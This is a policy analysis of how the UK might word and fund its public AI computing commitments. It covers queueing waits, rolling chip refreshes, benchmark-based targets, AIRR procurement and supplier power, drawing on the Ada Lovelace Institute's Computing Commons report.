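Short waits require spare capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, one machine runs jobs that arrive at random and vary in length. The average wait, measured in average job lengths, is u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of time the machine is busy. The wait is 4 job lengths at 80% use, 9 at 90%, and 19 at 95%. A real supercomputer runs many jobs at once, so its waits are shorter, but they also rise steeply as it nears full use.

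In the example, reducing use from 90% to 80% without turning away any work would take 1,250 more chips, which would cost £50 million, or £100 million at the higher price. A government that promises short waits therefore shouldn't also judge its operators on how full they keep the machine.

A standard based on the share of requests met is harder to control. Applicants can inflate their requests when they don't have to pay for computing time, and officials can improve the figures by declaring more proposals unsound or deterring applicants with a longer form. Independent reviewers would have to judge whether each request was sound and how much time it needed, without knowing how much capacity was available.

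Guarantees for small awards are much easier to fund. EuroHPC's two-day Playground route for firms already offers one. If the UK guaranteed 1,000 newcomers a year 10,000 GPU-hours each within a month, they would use at most 10 million GPU-hours, about a fifth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. UKRI could keep awarding the rest through competitions. The yearly limit on awards would also cap the cost to the Treasury, unlike a promise to meet a share of all requests.

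### Replacing a fifth of the chips every year

Under a rolling refresh, the example country spends £80 million a year to replace 2,000 of its 10,000 chips. If prices stay the same, the 10,000 chips together are 2.4 times as fast after five years as the original set. Replacing them all in the fifth year would make them 3.7 times as fast, because a rolling refresh leaves some chips in use that are several years old. But the rolling refresh gives researchers part of the improvement in each earlier year.

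The main advantage of a rolling refresh is that it protects against a bad year. If chip prices double in the fifth year, a country that buys everything that year gets half the speed it expected. With a rolling refresh, only the last of the five purchases costs more per chip, so the total is 2.0 times the original speed instead of 2.4, a loss of 16%.

The drawback of this protection is a mixed machine, with chips from five different years and no more than 2,000 from any one year's purchase. Engineers can spread a training job across several generations, but the fast chips often sit idle until the slow ones finish. Newer chips may also need more power and cooling than the building was designed for. A country that wants to train large models would do better to replace half of its chips every two or three years.

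A rolling refresh is also easy to abandon quietly. Skipping one year saves £80 million and leaves every chip running, so users may not notice at first. Ministers could guard against this by publishing the average age of the chips alongside the budget.

### The case for a plain number

Few people can check any of these formulas. An MP can ask how many chips a programme has and compare the answer with the promise, but checking an indexed budget or a share of "sound requests" takes a specialist, and officials can change the assumptions without changing the headline commitment.

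Dropping a commitment to a plain number is also embarrassing, because everyone can see what has been lost. After Labour cancelled the £900 million Edinburgh supercomputer, *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) describes a backlash from industry and researchers, followed quickly by a new commitment in the AI Opportunities Action Plan. techUK (2025) was still complaining about "inconsistent compute policy" a year after the cancellation. The clear figure probably helped to bring about a replacement, though it didn't save the original project.

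Plain numbers also give officials something to work towards. In its notices to suppliers, DSIT cites the twentyfold target as a reason for buying cloud computing for AIRR.

But a number can stay the same while its meaning changes. Davies and Vipra report that India first planned a single cluster of 10,000 GPUs, then moved to subsidising the use of companies' chips. The government easily passed 10,000 GPUs, but not in a single cluster. The UK could similarly reach 420 AI exaFLOPS by counting at a lower precision. A plain number works only if the government also fixes the unit, including the precision, whether sparsity counts, and how many chips have to work together.

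A government can keep its commitment simple by promising a minimum amount of computing and a maximum budget. In the example, it could guarantee the original speed and cap spending at £400 million. It can keep both promises unless chips cost more than 3.7 times as much as before. If prices only double, the guarantee costs £216 million and leaves £184 million for growth. This protects people who already depend on the machine, and the finance ministry knows the most it will have to pay. It doesn't ensure that capacity will keep up with new demand, so the government would still have to decide each time how much growth it wanted.

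### What the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends

The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 report, *Computing Commons*, makes the most detailed proposals for a commitment that can adapt. Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts for the report and held two discussions with academics and civil society groups. Their twelve recommendations cover the power of suppliers, coordination between programmes, long-term planning and environmental harm.

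Davies and Vipra want governments to set budgets and capability targets for a decade but stay flexible about what they buy. Officials would review the technology every year and the whole strategy every three to five years. Contracts would let governments buy in phases and choose equipment that operators can upgrade in parts. Davies and Vipra cite Isambard-AI's modular data centre as a model and ARCHER2 as a warning. ARCHER2 has only ordinary processors, which suit AI work poorly, and some now see that choice as the "wrong bet".

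They also recommend software that runs on many kinds of hardware. Staff at EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that runs ARCHER2, have found that software often locks users in for longer than the choice of machine does. A programme whose users can run their code only on Nvidia chips has to pay what Nvidia charges, even if its contract is flexible.

The ten-year budget seems more useful than the ten-year capability target. If the example's trends continued for a second five years, £400 million would buy 14 times the original speed if chip prices held steady, but only 3.4 times if they doubled in each five-year period. That range is too wide for officials to set a sensible speed target. Davies and Vipra may have expected this, since they suggest "broad performance and accessibility goals" rather than hardware specifications. Such goals are closer to a service standard, although Davies and Vipra don't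 propose a particular waiting time or share of requests. They also don't recommend an indexed budget or a frontier ratio.

DSIT's top official warned MPs that too many ten-year budgets could also make it harder to respond to new science. Davies and Vipra share part of this concern, warning that governments could overinvest if leading AI models come to need much less computing. A long budget reviewed every few years is a reasonable answer, provided the reviewers can cut it as well as increase it.

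### How far the UK has got

In its roadmap, the UK government promised to fund computing over several years and replace national systems in regular cycles, with enough time to plan. It hasn't said how long a cycle is or set aside money for later ones. The first replacement it names is a successor to the new Edinburgh supercomputer, which it intends to start buying in 2030 or later "with no loss of service". If the Edinburgh machine opens in early 2028 and lasts five years, starting in 2030 would leave about three years to find the money, choose a supplier and build. This is possible, but officials took much longer to replace ARCHER2.

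The government will also rewrite the whole roadmap in 2030. That is within the three to five years that Davies and Vipra recommend, but the 420 AI exaFLOPS target is due the same year, so the rewrite will come too late to correct the target and can only replace it. An annual technical review could catch problems such as a change in precision or a jump in memory prices while officials still had time to respond.

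UKRI has begun work on the promised Living Benchmarks Library, a collection of real research programs for testing computers. The project building it, UKRI Living Benchmarks, has 13 lead investigators from universities and research centres, headed by Garth Wells at Cambridge. Researchers and software engineers develop the tests together, anyone can suggest one, and all the code is open source. In autumn 2025 the project's website described the benchmarks as still in development.

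The project may have more than one purpose. CAKE's *UKRI Living Benchmarks*, a description on an academic website, emphasizes training and measuring the skills of research computing staff more. It describes plans for regular releases and a catalogue that includes datasets and scoring guides. Training is worthwhile, but teaching exercises wouldn't give a finance ministry a reliable unit to use in a supercomputer contract.

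DSIT doesn't mention the benchmark library in its notices about AIRR's cloud service or its new £750 million supercomputer. DSIT is only using those notices to collect information from suppliers and possible hosts, so the benchmarks could still appear in the final tenders.

Whether a government commits to maintaining rated speed or completed work could change the size of its order considerably. Suppose a new chip has 3.7 times the rated speed of an old one but completes researchers' jobs only 2.5 times as fast. A government that promised to maintain the original total rated speed would buy 2,700 new chips for £108 million, and researchers would get about a third less work done. To maintain the amount of work, it would need 4,000 chips, at £160 million.

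Someone also has to maintain the library. *An HPC Benchmark Survey and Taxonomy for Characterization* (2025) covers 13 collections of tests, including those that American and German centres assembled for buying their latest supercomputers. The well-known HPC Challenge collection appears to have been abandoned, and the survey describes the "silent sunsetting" of others as regrettable. If the UK set a target in the library's units and the project's grant then ended, the target would slowly lose its meaning.

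**Phased purchases.** In its notice about the £750 million AIRR supercomputer, DSIT reserves the right to change the requirements as needs and technology change. It also leaves room for a quantum computer and asks potential hosts how exposed they are to future electricity prices.

DSIT specifies a budget and a power supply for this machine, but not its speed or number of chips. The UK has therefore promised a fixed speed for AIRR as a whole while buying its largest part with a fixed budget. If hardware costs more than officials expect, this machine will be smaller, and AIRR will need more money to reach its target.

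An option to extend a contract can also help, because it lets the buyer keep an old machine running while prices are high. In 2025 plans that it has since set aside, UKRI expected a five-year contract for the Edinburgh machine, which it could extend by two years.

**Mixed buying and renting.** The UK also plans to rent some of AIRR's capacity. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025) describes a contract worth up to £250 million including VAT, with a basic amount of capacity and extra GPUs on demand. A later notice, DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026), proposes a single manager who would rent from several cloud companies. The contract would run until March 2029, with a possible extra year.

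This arrangement can split the price risk between the supplier and the government. If the manager agrees a fixed price for the basic capacity, the supplier bears the risk of a price rise on that capacity, while the government bears it on any capacity it adds on demand.

The contract also shows how a fixed budget shrinks. DSIT gave the same value in December 2025 and February 2026, although rents were rising. At October 2025 prices, the money would have rented nearly 5,000 H100s for the longest possible term. At March 2026 prices it would rent about 3,600, before the manager's fee. (Both figures assume $1.30 to the pound and the middle of the price range for one-year contracts.)

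Those 3,600 chips provide about 14 AI exaFLOPS, less than 4% of the planned expansion. They might not count towards the target, because even the extended contract would end in March 2030. A target for a single date gives officials little reason to rent, even when renting would serve researchers better.

UKRI is also spreading its risk across hardware. Its *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers* describes four smaller machines, each with a different type of hardware. If one kind of chip becomes scarce or expensive, UKRI can put more money into another, as long as users can move their programs to it.

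### Do chip suppliers gain the most?

Some critics think public compute programmes mainly enrich the companies that sell chips. Davies and Vipra warn that buying AI hardware can funnel public money into "already highly valued and monopolistic corporations". Some of their interviewees also said that governments weaken their bargaining position when they ask specifically for AI hardware, because fewer companies can supply it.

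Suppliers have also helped make the case for more spending. Keith Strier, who co-wrote the Atlantic Council essay urging governments to plan their compute, was an Nvidia vice-president and led the OECD's task force on the subject. He and his co-author, the economist Saurabh Mishra, examined 40 national AI strategies and found that only 1.2% of the text dealt with computing infrastructure. That is a fair criticism of the strategies, but it doesn't show that countries needed more chips. In Britain, the government's web page *AI Research Resource* (2026) lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia as partners in AIRR.

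One reply is that researchers would otherwise rent from cloud companies, which buy the same chips and add their own profit. This is convincing for work that would happen anyway, but much weaker for projects that exist only because the computing is free. The sums are also small for the suppliers, since the £1 billion for AIRR's expansion, spread over several years, is about 0.4% of what the largest cloud companies planned to spend in 2025 alone. AIRR is therefore too small to do much to strengthen Nvidia or lower its prices.

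In DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), the UK government acknowledges that a few large companies dominate AI hardware and plans to use AIRR's purchases of specialised chips to help newer suppliers. Officials expect the first contracts, with three British firms, to support more than 450 jobs, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026). This could create some competition, but chip suppliers still gain, even if they are different ones.

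Davies and Vipra suggest further protections. Governments could create independent bodies to oversee compute programmes, publish the reasons for funding decisions and make officials wait before taking jobs with suppliers. They could require users to publish their findings and share the models they train, so the public gets something back. Competition authorities could make dominant firms give rivals fair access to essential software such as CUDA, which programmers use to run code on Nvidia's chips. These measures address the objection more directly than buying British, although strict conditions on users might put off some companies with good projects.

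The wording of the commitment also affects how much suppliers gain. A promise to keep 10,000 chips running guarantees future orders, and an indexed budget guarantees that funding will track prices. If a government promises an amount of completed research work, any chip that can do the work may compete for the contract, including one that can do it with far fewer units. The UK government says one purpose of the Living Benchmarks Library is to allow this kind of competition, because tests designed around established products can exclude new ones.
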